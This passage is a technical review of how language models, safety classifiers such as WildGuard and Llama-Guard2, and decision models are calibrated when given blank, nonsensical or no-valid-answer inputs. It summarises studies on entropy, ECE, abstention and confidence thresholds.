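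The same study includes a small test of meaningless input. When the user's prompt was a single space, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5% and Llama-Guard2 put it at 98.9%. These high probabilities don't clearly show a fault, since a blank message is harmless and "safe" is arguably the right label. A more revealing result is that Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% for the blank prompt to 18.2% for the word "unsafe" alone.

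Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label on a blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This puts the blank input at 50% for each label, as Gupta and colleagues want for invalid text, but it can badly distort predictions on real text. If WildGuard rates a prompt 90% safe, dividing by its blank-input probabilities (0.90/0.995 for safe and 0.10/0.005 for unsafe) and rescaling makes the prompt 96% unsafe. Making the models unsure about blank input did not reliably improve their calibration on real prompts. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, while Llama-Guard2's fell from 22.9% to 20.0%.

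### Descriptions that fit no diagnosis

Sharma and colleagues gave four models symptom descriptions that matched none of the available diagnoses, such as migraine symptoms when the labels included arthritis, asthma and dengue. They measured entropy, which is at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits for six labels.

They compared token probabilities and stated percentages with their own method. For each candidate diagnosis, the language model writes invented patient descriptions. A second model converts these and the real description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The method keeps the diagnoses whose invented descriptions are closest to the real one, then repeats the process with a stricter limit each time. Each diagnosis's probability is its share of those kept at the end.

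The table gives average entropy in bits, first on ordinary descriptions and then on those that fit no label.

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated percentages | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 → 1.0 | 0.90 → 1.0 | 0.08 → 2.5 |
| Med42-8B | 0.72 → 1.0 | 0.60 → 0.7 | 0.10 → 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.67 → 1.1 | 1.30 → 1.2 | 0.06 → 2.5 |

For the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, entropy on the unfamiliar descriptions was 2.1 bits for token probabilities, 0.9 for stated percentages and 2.5 for the proposed method. A prediction with an entropy of 1.0 bits is still fairly confident. If the other labels share the remaining probability equally, 1.0 bits corresponds to a confidence of about 0.84 in the top label, and 2.1 bits to about 0.5.

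Token probabilities became less certain when no diagnosis fitted. Stated percentages hardly changed, and Qwen's became slightly more certain. Uncertainty rose far more with the proposed method, though not always to the maximum. On a dental dataset with three labels, it reached only 0.9 of a possible 1.58 bits with Med42. These averages also don't show how much the uncertainty of ordinary and unfamiliar cases overlaps, which matters for setting a rejection threshold.

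The method replaces the model's prediction instead of adjusting its confidence, so this result should not be credited to calibration. On the case reports, a simple classifier that matched each text to the nearest diagnosis had an ECE of 1.45% after temperature scaling, slightly better than the proposed method's 1.66%. The entropy comparison does not include that classifier, so it is unknown whether it would have made equally uncertain predictions on the unfamiliar descriptions.

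Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out nonsense inputs, which they call "trivial to flag". The RoBERTa results give reason to doubt that, at least when token probabilities are used to flag them. Sharma and colleagues' method might struggle too, because a scrambled description of asthma contains the same words as the original and could still resemble the invented asthma cases.

### Nonsense and missing answers

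Current models can recognise some kinds of nonsense when asked directly. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had people and two small language models rate odd sentences, such as "Every pie knows Eva", from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (makes sense). People's ratings averaged about 3.9, while Llama 3.1's most common rating was 1 and Phi-4 Mini's was 2. If anything, the models rated sentences as nonsense too often. But most of these sentences are grammatical, and a model that can rate one as nonsense may still label it "positive" when a prompt asks only for its sentiment.

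Large language models can also recover meaning from some scrambled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), three models received competition mathematics problems along with written reasoning whose words had all been shuffled. They still answered correctly 62% to 90% of the time, well above their accuracy without the reasoning. The reasoning may state the answer outright, so the models may not have needed much word order to find it. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models can work out the proper order of jumbled keywords with help from an ordinary question that follows them. Expecting random labels would be too strict when a model can recover the text's meaning.

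Most recent tests use sensible text but remove the correct answer, so the inputs are more like requests that fit none of the labels than like gibberish. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with mathematics questions and let models abstain. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time, and the range across nine models was 9.9% to 52.2%. The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the stated penalty for a wrong choice. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash explicitly that there might be no valid option reduced its rate of invalid choices from 31.2% to 9.1% on questions it reliably got right when the answer was present. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that even the best models abstained in fewer than 40% of cases in a clinical test with missing information.

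Decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option, are a useful comparison because developers train some of them specifically for calibration. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave Jev and two similar models lists with no correct option. The models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the options were random, but only 7% to 37% of the time when the options came from human rights cases and were plausible but wrong. This matches the pattern in outlier detection, where inputs close to the familiar data are the hardest to reject.

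Good calibration also did not make Jev hand over difficult questions. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that Jev had an ECE of 0.03 on one set of questions, and that its confidence separated right from wrong answers on real tasks with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet when Jev could pass a question to a stronger model, it did so on only 3 of its 40 errors. Applying a threshold to its confidence would work better. Thresholding works less well when the input is misleading. With an outdated summary in the prompt, the AUROC of the 11 models tested ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 and was below chance for seven of them.

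A threshold also depends on the text used to set it. Brom and Weigang used English requests to set a threshold for Jev at which accepted answers would be at least 95% accurate. Accepted answers met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales, and thresholds set on clean text missed their targets on text with ordinary typing errors. In exploratory runs, training a smaller open model on text with typing errors raised its accuracy on such text without lowering its accuracy on clean text.

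These probabilities still sum to one over the options supplied, which is part of the difficulty. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding an option to Jev's list changes the relative odds of the existing ones. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoided this but lowered accuracy by about nine points. It would also allow every option to get a low probability.

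No study seems to have calibrated a large language model in several ways and compared its responses to invalid text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which involved matching legal citations to court holdings. Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added a "none of these" option. He tested an open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 similar questions, with either the correct labels or Jev's probabilities as targets.

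| Qwen3-8B | ECE | Chose a holding when none fitted | Chose "none" when one fitted | AUROC for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.504 | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 |
| Jev's probabilities | 0.025 | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 |
| Correct labels | 0.023 | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, but the model then chose a wrong holding more often when none fitted. This is partly because the original model answered "none" to most questions, whether or not that was right. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking, so a threshold on the probability of "none" would work better afterwards. But the training data included questions whose correct answer was "none", so the fine-tuning was closer to training with an extra "invalid" label than to calibration. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions is more informative, because their calibration errors are almost the same but they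 differ by seven points in how often they chose a holding when none fitted, and by 0.11 in AUROC.
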